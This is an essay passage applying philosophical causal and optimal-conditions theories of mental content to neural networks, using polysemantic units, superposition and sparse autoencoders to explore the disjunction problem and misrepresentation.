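# Causal and Optimal-Conditions Theories of Mental Content Applied to Neural Networks

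## What do these theories explain, and why are many causes a problem?

Causal theories of mental content, from the philosophy of mind, explain what a mental state is about by what causes it. Roughly, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known versions between 1977 and 1990. All three had to explain how a thought can be about dogs only, when other things can also cause it. The same problem arises for artificial neural networks, the systems behind current image recognition and language models, because a single component of a network often responds to many different inputs. Anyone who wants to say what the component represents has to say which of those inputs count.

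### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines whether the state is correct or mistaken. A thought with the content "there is a dog in the garden" is correct if there is a dog in the garden and mistaken if there is only a fox. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) separates the search for vehicles from the question of what makes a vehicle represent what it does. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple processors, take the vehicles to be activation levels or connection strengths. This is an empirical claim, and it doesn't explain why a given activation is about dogs.

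A state misrepresents when the world does not match its content. Philosophers commonly treat the possibility of error as a test of whether something represents at all. The test also appears in work on neural networks, such as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which includes it among the conditions on representation.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the verb "mean". "Those spots mean measles" entails that the patient has measles, so nobody can go on to say that he hasn't got it. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural. Thoughts can be false too, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats mental content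 as a form of non-natural meaning. This is a problem for causal theorists, who start from the link between an effect and its cause, which is natural meaning, and must use it to explain content that can be false.

Grice's own explanation of the bell does not help causal theorists. On his account, a person means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognising that intention. An intention already has a content, so the account explains one sort of content by another, which causal theorists want to avoid. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) demanded a theory of this form: "R represents S" is true if and only if C, where the wording of C contains no semantic or intentional terms, such as "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". Fodor's demand reflects a worry that meaning might otherwise have no place in the natural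 order. The demand also matters in practice for neural networks, because an engineer can write "dog" next to a component in a diagram, and the component then stands for dogs by convention, as the sign "%" stands for per cent. A causal theory is meant to let us work out whether the component would represent dogs if nobody had labelled it.

Fodor knew of only two naturalistic candidates for C, the condition under which one thing represents another. They were resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance hopeless. If a picture resembles a man, the man resembles the picture, but he does not represent it. Stampe's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played a part in producing it. Laboratory practice also suggests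 a causal account. Cummins observes that researchers call a structure in a frog's visual cortex a motion detector because it tends to be active when something moves in front of the frog and not otherwise. It is natural to conclude that this covariation is all that makes it a motion detector.

### How a network turns an input into activations

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of many small, similar steps. Take an image classifier, a network that receives a photograph and returns a label such as "dog". The photograph enters as a list of numbers, the pixel values. A unit, or artificial neuron, receives some list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

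a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is a single number called the unit's activation. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so a unit's activation can be zero for many inputs.

Units are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, the first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the final layer produces one score for each label. The classifier returns the label with the highest score. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the usual picture, in which early layers may come to detect edges, while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

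Training starts from roughly random weights. A program runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The training distribution is the range of photographs used and how often each kind occurs. The labels apply only to the final scores. Nothing in the ordinary procedure specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to, so people have to find out afterwards.

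They can also study a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, read as a single quantity. If three units have the activations 2, 0 and 1, a direction with the weights 0.8, 0 and 0.6 has the value 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the items in a network that bear content are in general neither single neurons nor sets of neurons, and can be identified only after a change of coordinates such as a rotation. A single unit is still the easiest vehicle to think about, and the problem of many causes arises in the same way for a direction.

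A hypothetical unit in a late layer of an image classifier counts as firing when its activation passes a fixed threshold. Someone shows the network 1,000 images and records how many make the unit fire.

| What the image shows | Images | Images for which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 200 | 180 |
| A fox | 100 | 30 |
| Something else | 700 | 14 |
| All images | 1,000 | 224 |

Most people who saw these figures would call it a dog unit and say it makes a mistake when it fires for a fox. Both claims are hard to justify with a causal theory.

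### Why error disappears

Fodor calls the simplest view the crude causal theory. As Cummins presents it in his chapter *Covariance II*, each occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur. Dogs reliably make the example unit fire, so on this theory the unit represents dogs, which is the answer we want in this case.

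Fodor argued that a simple causal theory cannot account for error. Suppose that a state R has the content S because S causes R. Only what is actually the case can cause anything, so whenever S causes R, S is the case and R is correct. R can therefore be wrong only when something else, T, causes it. The theorist would like to call such an R "wild" and say that it is false because it still has the content S. But T is now also a cause of R, and if causes determine content, T belongs in the content as much as S does. The content becomes "S or T", which is true whenever T is, so an R caused by T is correct after all.

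The disjunction problem arises when we substitute foxes for T. The unit then represents dogs or foxes, so its responses to all 30 foxes were correct. The same reasoning makes its responses to the 14 other images, and to any cause found later, correct as well.

The unit fires for only 30 foxes in 100, but Cummins's argument about a similar case suggests that foxes can't be excluded as too unreliable a cause. In his example, a cat called Graycat sets off somebody's dog symbol. If the circumstances of the episode are described in enough detail, Graycat causes the symbol reliably in those circumstances. People can also make the same mistake systematically, as someone does who takes every shrew for a mouse. Cummins's argument is stronger for a network than for a person, because a trained classifier normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same image. The 30 fox images that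 made the unit fire will therefore make it fire again.

The 20 dogs that the unit missed cause a similar difficulty. *Covariance II* points out that if some cats never set off a symbol, a causal theorist has no evident reason to say that the symbol covers all cats, when it might cover only those that do set it off. Applied to the unit, this reasoning removes the 20 dogs from its content, just as it added 30 foxes. The content then covers exactly those images for which the unit fires, so the unit is never mistaken.

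Fodor said that this argument was not decisive, and he still thought that something along causal lines was the best hope for a scientific psychology of belief. He concluded that a causal theorist must add a condition that distinguishes the causes that fix content from the rest, and must state it without semantic terms.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from information, which he took from the mathematical theory of communication and adapted. The definition, as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates it, is this. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

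P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The second clause excludes whatever was already certain. The probabilities must also rest on a lawful dependence. If one telephone rings whenever somebody dials another's number, but only by coincidence, its ringing carries no information about the other call.

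Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not that s is both, since the probability of both together may be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C gives B a probability of 0.91 and B gives A the same probability, C may give A a probability below 0.9, even though each link meets the threshold. Dretske thought a copy of a copy should carry the same information as the original. He also argued that no lower threshold fits the connection between information and knowledge, because someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

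A signal usually carries many pieces of information. Any signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and Dretske calls the second piece nested in the first. To get from information to content, he needed to pick out one piece. According to Cummins's summary in the chapter after *Covariance II*, Dretske identifies a state's semantic content with the part of its information that is nested in no other part. A state that carries the information "square" therefore has the content "square", not "rectangle".

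This definition rules out error. If a state carries the information that p, then p has probability 1 given the state, and so p is true. Dretske himself insisted that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Since a state's semantic content is part of the information it carries, that content is always true.

The example unit fired 224 times, 180 of them for dogs, so the probability of a dog given firing is 180/224, or 0.80. The probability of a dog or a fox is 210/224, or 0.94. Neither reaches the 1 that Dretske's definition requires. The long disjunction of dogs, foxes and the other things that set the unit off does reach 1, and the most specific proposition of this sort describes exactly the images that make it fire. Dretske's definition therefore gives the same result as the crude causal theory.

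Relaxing Dretske's demand for certainty does not give a principled reason to assign the content "dog". Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, objected that no real detector meets the demand. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that are not there, and physicists routinely report standard errors. Suppes saw nothing wrong with information that decays along a chain, and asked Dretske to allow for it. His case is good for measurement, and trained networks are surely more like particle counters than like ideal gauges. But adding an alternative to a proposition can never make it less probable, so "dog or fox" always does at least as well as "dog", and the stricter the threshold, the more it favours the disjunction. At a threshold of 0.90, "dog or fox" passes and "dog" fails. At 0.80, "dog" just passes and would win because it is more specific,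 so responses to foxes would count as errors, but the only reason to choose 0.80 is that it gives the answer one had in mind.

Fodor concluded from such cases that if content follows correlation, a state represents whatever it correlates with best, and it correlates better with the disjunction than with either half. This holds for the example unit if the correlation is read from the state to the world, as in Dretske's definition. A measure that also counts the animals the unit misses may rank "dog" above "dog or fox", since the unit fires for 90 per cent of the dogs but only 70 per cent of the dogs and foxes together.

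Removing the foxes from the sample doesn't help either, because Dretske's laws cover what would happen as well as what does. Fodor illustrates this with Dretske's own treatment of an imaginary planet that has both water and XYZ, a different liquid that nobody there can tell from water. On Dretske's view, someone who learned the word "water" only from samples of XYZ still has a concept that covers both liquids, because water would have called up the concept if it had been present. Likewise, if a fox would make the unit fire, the unit's content covers foxes even if nobody ever shows it one.

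Dretske saw this problem and tried to solve it by letting only the correlations from a learning period fix content. For a time, Fodor favoured appealing to optimal conditions, under which only the right things would cause the state.

### Four kinds of unwanted cause

The fox is an unwanted cause, one that triggers a state but isn't part of that state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts unwanted causes into four kinds, and a proposed condition may rule out one kind but not another. The entry is about brains, but one of its kinds, look-alikes, carries over directly to networks. The network counterparts given here for the other kinds are inferences by analogy.

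Look-alikes include foxes at odd angles or in poor light, wolves that pass for German Shepherds, and stuffed or papier-mâché dogs. For the example unit, the look-alikes are the 30 foxes and perhaps some of the 14 other images, such as a photograph of a plush toy. Landau and Keren use such a case to apply the disjunction problem to machine learning. They argue that if bad light or noise lets a horse trigger the state that dogs trigger, covariation alone gives no reason to say that the state represents a dog.

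Direct interference with the brain can also produce a mental state. The entry mentions LSD, microelectrodes, tumours and quantum fluctuations. A thought of a dog is not about any of these, even when one of them causes it. In a network, the counterpart is an intervention, in which a researcher overwrites an activation to see what changes downstream. A hardware fault that corrupts a stored number would be another example. Interventions are among the main tools for studying networks, and using them as evidence about content assumes that an activation keeps its usual meaning when a researcher produces it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes interventions that in effect put a system into the state of representing a given content. If the researcher's action were among the causes that fix content, the unit would represent "a dog, or someone editing this number",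 and the experiment would no longer test what it was meant to test.

Thoughts can cause other thoughts. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes a person think of dogs, and that thought is about dogs rather than the question that caused it. An image classifier has no close parallel, because it takes in only pixels and no train of thought leads from one image to the next. The nearest case is a photograph of a lead and an empty basket that activates the unit because such objects often appear beside dogs. Language models provide a closer parallel, since a question about Fido may activate a state that otherwise occurs with text about dogs, even though the question doesn't contain the word "dog".

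The last kind consists of the intermediate links between the dog and the state. Light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the thought, so a theory of content has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the image. In a network, the chain runs from the dog to the light on a camera's sensor, then to the pixel values and the activations of the earlier layers. Philosophers call this the distality problem. It differs from the problem of the fox because the fox appears in place of the dog, whereas the pixels are there every time, whether the unit is right or wrong.

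### Why interpreters of networks need an answer

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often rely on covariation. They collect the inputs that activate a unit or direction and label it with a description that fits most of them. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) objects that a unit's semantic content remains highly under-determined even when the unit seems to correlate with a definite feature of reality. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to studies that compare the internal activations of different models. They argue that a structural match does not show why a state has one content rather than another, or how to tell correct representation from error or noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats as an open question whether a vehicle's content is fixed by its relation to inputs in the environment, its relation to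 behaviour, or some other property.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that nearly, but not perfectly, follows a simple procedure for comparing shapes. When the network gives the wrong answer for two different shapes, we would like to explain the error by saying that some part of the network misrepresented them as the same. This explanation requires that the part can represent the shapes as the same even when they are different. If the part's content is always widened to include whatever causes it, then the part was correct, and misrepresentation can't explain the error.

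How an engineer should repair the network also depends on what the unit represents. Suppose the classifier labels a fox "dog" and the example unit fired. If the unit represents dogs, it misrepresented the fox, and an engineer might retrain the network until the unit no longer fires for foxes. If it represents dogs or foxes, it was correct, and the engineer should look later in the network for the place where "dog or fox" became "dog".

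## How do different inputs come to produce the same state in a network?

A unit turns a long list of numbers into a single number, so some different inputs are bound to give it the same activation. For example, a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and no added constant has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. If one input comes from an earlier unit that responds to muzzles and the other from one that responds to floppy ears, a muzzle alone can produce the same activation as a pair of floppy ears alone, and the two cases can't be told apart from that activation.

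This arithmetic lets different inputs produce the same state in four kinds of situation. A state may respond to one kind of object in many views, which is what an engineer wants. It may respond to things that look alike, such as dogs and some foxes, or to an image designed to trigger it. It may also respond to several kinds of thing with nothing obvious in common, and researchers then call the unit polysemantic. These situations seem to call for different conclusions about the state's content, but a list of the inputs that activate a unit doesn't distinguish them.

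### One object in many views

When a dog turns its head, nearly every pixel in a photograph of it changes, but the label should stay the same. Training therefore favours states in later layers that are invariant to pose, distance and lighting, meaning that they vary little when these change. The causes of an invariant state already form a long disjunction (a dog from the front, a dog from the side, a dog in the shade), but this is harmless because "dog" covers all of them.

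In 2021, Goh and colleagues found an extreme case in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. According to Gupta and Kumar's *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), a single unit may fire for a photograph of a famous person, a drawing of that person and an image of the person's written name. The photograph and the drawing both depict the person, so "this person" is a natural content for either response. But if the unit represents the person as present in the image, it misrepresents an image that shows only the name. If it represents anything to do with the person, all three responses are correct. The unit's covariation with its inputs fits both descriptions, so it does not settle which content the unit has.

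### Things that look alike

Sometimes the pixels of a photograph do not settle which of two animals it shows. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains that the best possible output depends on the probability of each label given the pixels. If all mistakes count equally, a classifier makes the fewest errors by returning the most probable label. Suppose that 70 per cent of blurry photographs of a reddish animal with pointed ears show dogs and 30 per cent show foxes. The best classifier labels all of them "dog" and is wrong about the foxes, and more training on similar photographs would not help. This standard applies only to the final label, so a unit in the middle of the network may do no harm by responding to both animals if later units can separate them.

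Other confusions come from accidental correlations in the training data. Freiesleben cites work by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) on a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a state in such a network occurs when a husky stands in snow, we could say that the state misrepresents the husky as a wolf or that it correctly represents snow.

The same doubt applies to directions that researchers find using labelled examples. In a method introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, researchers collect images with and without some object, such as a basketball, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The probe's weights define a direction. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may be for orange rather than for basketballs.

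### Images built to trigger a response

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise that people couldn't see. Brown and colleagues (2017) printed a small patch that made classifiers label any object next to it as a toaster. Freiesleben discusses both cases, which researchers call adversarial examples.

Tiny changes to an input can have large effects because a unit adds up so many terms. Suppose a unit reads 150,000 pixel values directly, on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights whose average size is 0.01. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. No single pixel changes noticeably, but the weighted sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Real classifiers have many layers, so the attacker has to calculate which way to move each pixel,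 using the same method that training uses to adjust the weights but applying it to the image.

People can also adjust an image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and the resulting images often look like nothing in nature. Training does little to prevent such images from activating the unit. As Freiesleben notes, even the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that have some probability of occurring, and the network has to extrapolate for all others.

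A theory of content may not be able to dismiss these responses as noise. Freiesleben also discusses work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argued that networks learn patterns, such as fine textures, that reliably accompany a label in ordinary photographs but that people do not use. If the noise on the panda contains a texture typical of gibbons, a state that responds to this texture is wrong about the animal but right about the texture. Freiesleben himself takes the case to show that networks often fail to learn which features matter most, since the panda's shape should have overruled the texture. Both claims may be true, but they do not settle whether the state was ever about gibbons. For one of Fodor's later proposals, the key question is whether the engineered response depends on the ordinary one.

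### Units with unrelated causes

In all these cases, one can guess what the inputs have in common. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found units for which this is hard to guess. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the layer before the final scores, they took the 100 test images that activated it most strongly and cropped each image to the part that mattered for the activation. The crops for unit 1929 showed lipsticks and wild boars.

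To measure how clearly a unit's images divide into distinct groups, they used CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and ran an algorithm that sorts the crops into two groups. Because the algorithm returns two groups even for a unit that responds to only one thing, they measured how much farther apart crops from different groups are, on average, than crops from the same group. This measure separates units like 1929 from units like 712, which responds to the structure of coral, and 1498, which responds to lines. Some units fall in between, such as 1506, which responds to white spots on dark round objects and on the wings of birds. Whether that is one feature or two seems to depend on who is describing it.

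Dreyer and colleagues then calculated which earlier units produced each response. In the simplest case, an earlier unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight, the term wᵢxᵢ in the formula for a unit. The contributions to unit 1929 formed two clusters, one for lipsticks and one for boars. The two kinds of image therefore activate the unit through different combinations of earlier units, much as the inputs 2 and 0 gave the same sum as the inputs 0 and 2. The study covers only each unit's strongest responses, and it uses CLIP's measure of similarity in place of human judgement, which Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

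In 2025, Gupta and Kumar proposed a score for polysemanticity and applied it to the same type of network. The score is the product of three numbers: how well the image patches that activate a unit fall into clusters, how well the clusters match the labels of the images, and how clearly each cluster matches one verbal description. Each number is scaled so that 0.5 means no better than chance. Units in the last block of layers scored higher than units in the block before it. Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch in an image with a patch from one of the unit's clusters, which raised the unit's activation more than control patches did. This is good evidence that the clusters contain real causes of the response.

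The finding about depth is less secure. Late layers respond more to things with labels and names anyway, which raises two of the three measures. A unit that responds to Labradors and poodles could score highly, even though "dog" covers both. Gupta and Kumar's chance baseline for the clustering measure is random rotations of the same points. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so the rotated points should cluster just as well as the originals, and the comparison can hardly show that the clusters are real.

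### Superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a feature as a structure in the activations, such as a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept.

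A layer with two units is enough to show how superposition works. Let three features lie along the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is rounded from 0.7071, the number that gives C the same length as A and B. When one feature is present, the activations of the two units are the numbers in its direction, and when two features are present, their numbers add up. To read a feature, we calculate the value of its direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations (their dot product with the direction). We count the feature as present if this value exceeds 0.72.

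| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Features that pass 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | A |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | B |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | C |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | A, B and C |

Two units can represent three features, A, B and C, without error as long as only one feature is present at a time. Both units are polysemantic. The first, for example, has an activation of 1 for A and 0.71 for C, so if A stood for lipsticks and C for boars, it would behave rather like unit 1929. But when A and B occur together, the reading for C is 1.41, which falsely indicates that C is present.

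The false C arises because three features share two units, not because of a look-alike or an attack on the network. No better threshold would fix it. The activations (1, 1) are exactly those that C alone would produce at 1.41 times its usual strength, so the two situations can't be told apart from this layer alone. Such collisions should be rarer in real networks, because a layer with thousands of units has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles. Their overlaps can be far smaller than 0.71, so several features would have to occur together to produce a false one.

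Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when a network has at least as many units as features. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, emphasise an even simpler source of polysemantic units. In their example, a system uses one position in a list of three numbers for "noun", one for "singular" and one for "animal". If the system performs only linear steps, we can rewrite it to spread each concept over all three positions without changing its outward behaviour. Functions that act on each unit separately, such as the one that turns negative sums into zero, give single units a somewhat special status, but polysemantic units still occur.

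If features are merely spread over several units, without overlap, the correct directions give a clean reading of each one, but under superposition even the correct directions will sometimes give a false reading.

### The case against single units

Freiesleben doubted that single units represent concepts, for reasons that do not depend on superposition. On his view, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept are present and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He judged that the evidence for single units was insufficient on both conditions.

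Much of that evidence came from network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. People mark the region of an image that shows, say, an aeroplane, and researchers compare it with the region where a unit is most active. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Freiesleben notes that the best examples reached only about 0.30, and that Bau and colleagues counted a score of 0.04 as a match. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while in one network up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

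The figures from removing units seem to me the weaker part of this argument. If 37 units respond to aeroplanes, the other 36 may make up for the loss of one, so a small effect is compatible with all 37 carrying information about aeroplanes together. But this would be a reason to look for a vehicle spread over many units, which is Freiesleben's point. Leavitt and Morcos found that training a network to have less selective units can even improve its performance, so a successful network need not have one unit for each concept.

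### How sparse autoencoders find features

If features lie along directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool of recent years is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It has two steps. An encoder turns the activations of a layer, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, one for each feature in a dictionary. A decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number in z. Writing D for the dictionary of directions, training reduces

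‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where none of the numbers in z is negative. The first part measures how badly the features rebuild the activations. The second part is a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, and λ sets its weight. The designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by using tiny numbers and very long directions. In other versions there is no penalty, and the autoencoder simply keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

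This procedure uses no labels such as "dog" or "lipstick". People or automated systems label the features afterwards by the inputs that activate them, as they do with units. A team at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and one feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers judge an autoencoder partly by how well it rebuilds a network's activations, and partly by how well the network still performs when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Neither test shows that a feature has a single meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that people still have to judge subjectively whether an autoencoder has found the basic units of meaning in a network.

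By that standard, the features respond more uniformly than units. Barez and colleagues report that many features are substantially less mixed than single units, and that some influence what the model does. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) propose a rival method for vision models, but they also rate the standard sparse autoencoder's features as more coherent than the original units. These findings support the view that single units are often the wrong things to examine. They are weaker evidence for superposition, since methods of this kind can find interpretable features even without superposition.

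### Are the features the network's own vehicles?

A vehicle in a network should be something the network has whether or not anybody studies it. The features found by sparse autoencoders may not meet this condition. Paulo and Belrose (2026), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries, often with fewer than half of their features in common. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, and broad families of features may recur even when their members do not, so the instability affects some claims about content more than others.

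The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several. A feature for the word "bank" in any sense may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which seems like an improvement, or it may split into detectors for particular words. The researcher chooses the size, and it would be odd if the content of a state in the network depended on that choice.

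Feature absorption resembles the problem of the 20 dogs that the example unit missed. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". When "short" occurs, the general feature should be active too, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the specific feature is active, and that feature's direction has come to include part of the general feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues (2025) detect such cases with a probe that responds to the initial S even when the general feature doesn't. If a feature's content is whatever it covaries with, the general feature means "starts with S, but is not the word *short*". It seems more sensible to say that it means "starts with S" and that the autoencoder has made it unreliable.

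Even an autoencoder that has found exactly the right directions for A, B and C could describe a state wrongly. In the example with two units, suppose that A and B occur together. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations (1, 1) perfectly with A and B at 1 each, for a total of 2, or with C alone, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is lower for C, so the autoencoder could represent the state as C even though A and B are present. More generally, as Barez and colleagues explain, when directions overlap heavily, different combinations of features can produce the same activations.

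Recent work has reduced some of these faults. Bağcı and colleagues rate a variant from 2025, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, as stable from run to run, though it still doesn't reconstruct the activations exactly. Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a language model together with its autoencoder and kept the feature directions nearly perpendicular to one another, so that each state has only one description in terms of features. This makes the features part of the network by design, so we learn less from it about networks trained in the ordinary way.

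### What does the lipstick and boar unit represent?

The crude causal theory would give unit 1929 the content "lipstick or boar". This might be right if later layers treated the two alike, but it raises the problem Fodor identified, that the unit could then never be mistaken.

We could instead call the unit ambiguous, like the word "bank". Each response would then mean either "lipstick" or "boar", and something would have to determine which. The routes that Dreyer and colleagues found could do this, since we can assign a new image to whichever cluster of contributions it most resembles. Bağcı and colleagues turn such routes into separate parts of the network by grouping the contributions that drive a unit and dividing its incoming weights among several subunits, one for each group. If an earlier unit contributes mainly to one group, its whole weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise,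 all the subunits get an equal share. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits together produce the same sum and the network's output does not change. But if the route determines the content, the vehicle becomes the unit together with the earlier units that drive it. Later layers also receive only the sum from this unit, so distinguishing a lipstick from a boar there depends on other units.

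The unit might also represent only one of the two and activate for the other by mistake. This seems unlikely for unit 1929, because a boar does not look like a lipstick and nothing about the unit suggests that it represents one rather than the other, but it is a serious possibility in other cases. Suppose that a direction represents horses but sometimes activates in error, for instance in response to a cow in the dark. A researcher who collects the inputs that activate it will find horses and cows, and may well conclude that the direction is polysemantic. The list of inputs would look the same if the direction represented both animals and never activated in error. A method that keeps dividing such states until each responds to only one kind of thing could therefore remove real errors from our description of the network.

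Similarity gives limited help in deciding between these readings. A cow in the dark looks like a horse, so a mistake is a natural explanation when both produce the same state. But the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks use patterns people overlook, so two things that look unrelated to us may share a texture that the network responds to.

I think unit 1929 is the wrong vehicle on its own, because two routes lead to it and each has a more uniform set of causes than the unit itself. Choosing a vehicle with more uniform causes would also help with the example unit, which fired for 180 dogs, 30 foxes and 14 other things. Suppose the 14 other things all reach the unit by separate routes, and we find a direction that is active only for the dogs and foxes. The probability of a dog is 0.80 when the unit is active, and 180/210, or 0.86, when this direction is active. The foxes remain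 because they look like dogs and presumably activate many of the same earlier units. A different direction might separate some of them from the dogs. But if a fox and a dog produce the same activations throughout a layer, every direction in that layer has the same value for both, so no choice of vehicle there can make the response to the fox count as a mistake.

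## Can a clause about optimal conditions exclude the unwanted causes?

A fox at dusk may pass for a dog, but at noon and from two metres away it usually doesn't. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that only what happens in good conditions should fix a state's content. In its full form, the proposal is this:

R represents X if, under optimal conditions, R would occur when X is present, only when X is present, and because X is present.

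The wording follows Cummins, who builds this version from John Locke's ideas in the part of his 1989 book that begins with the chapter *Mental Representation and Meaning*. The word "when" rules out a content that covers only some dogs, "only when" rules out the content "dog or fox", and "because" rules out things that merely occur alongside dogs, such as their fleas.

Under the clause, foxes count towards the content of R only if they would cause R when conditions are optimal. If they wouldn't, R means "dog", and an R that a fox causes at dusk is false. Similarly, the example unit's responses to the 30 foxes would be errors if no fox would make the unit fire under optimal conditions.

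The clause uses "if" rather than "if and only if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all offered sufficient conditions for content, so a thought about a number or a unicorn may get its content some other way.

### Stampe, Stalnaker and Fodor

Stampe made the earliest of these proposals in 1977, in *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*, where he called the relevant background circumstances fidelity conditions. The term risks assuming what the theory should explain, because fidelity is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy is a semantic notion. Fodor found this fault in an earlier formulation of Stampe's, on which an object represents a situation only if we could learn from it what the situation is, "should it be a faithful representation". In Fodor's example, we can learn what Chairman Mao looks like from a faithful portrait because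 it is a portrait of him, so our ability to learn this doesn't explain why it is a portrait of him. A theory of fidelity conditions therefore has to say what the conditions are without using the word "faithful".

Robert Stalnaker's version, in *Inquiry* (1984), concerns beliefs. To believe that p is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one would be in only if p, and would be in because of p or something that entails p. Stalnaker doesn't require that one would be in the state whenever p is true, so he need not assume that people would believe every truth if conditions were good enough. But "only if" can't separate a content from weaker ones. A state that occurs only if a dog is present also occurs only if a mammal is present, and the presence of a dog entails the presence of a mammal, so both contents meet the condition. Stalnaker also tied belief to action, holding that people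 tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. This might favour "dog" over "mammal" in someone who fetches a lead, but it relies on more than covariation.

Fodor held a version of the view in "Psychosemantics", a paper that circulated as a typescript in the 1980s. He appealed to what would produce a belief if the mechanisms that form beliefs were working as they should in optimal circumstances. He had rejected this general account by 1987, when he published a book with the same title, but he kept a more modest use of optimal conditions for observational concepts such as "red". Psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli affect perception, can describe the lighting, distance and contrast at which red things reliably make people see red, and it can do so in terms of wavelengths and angles, without mentioning meanings.

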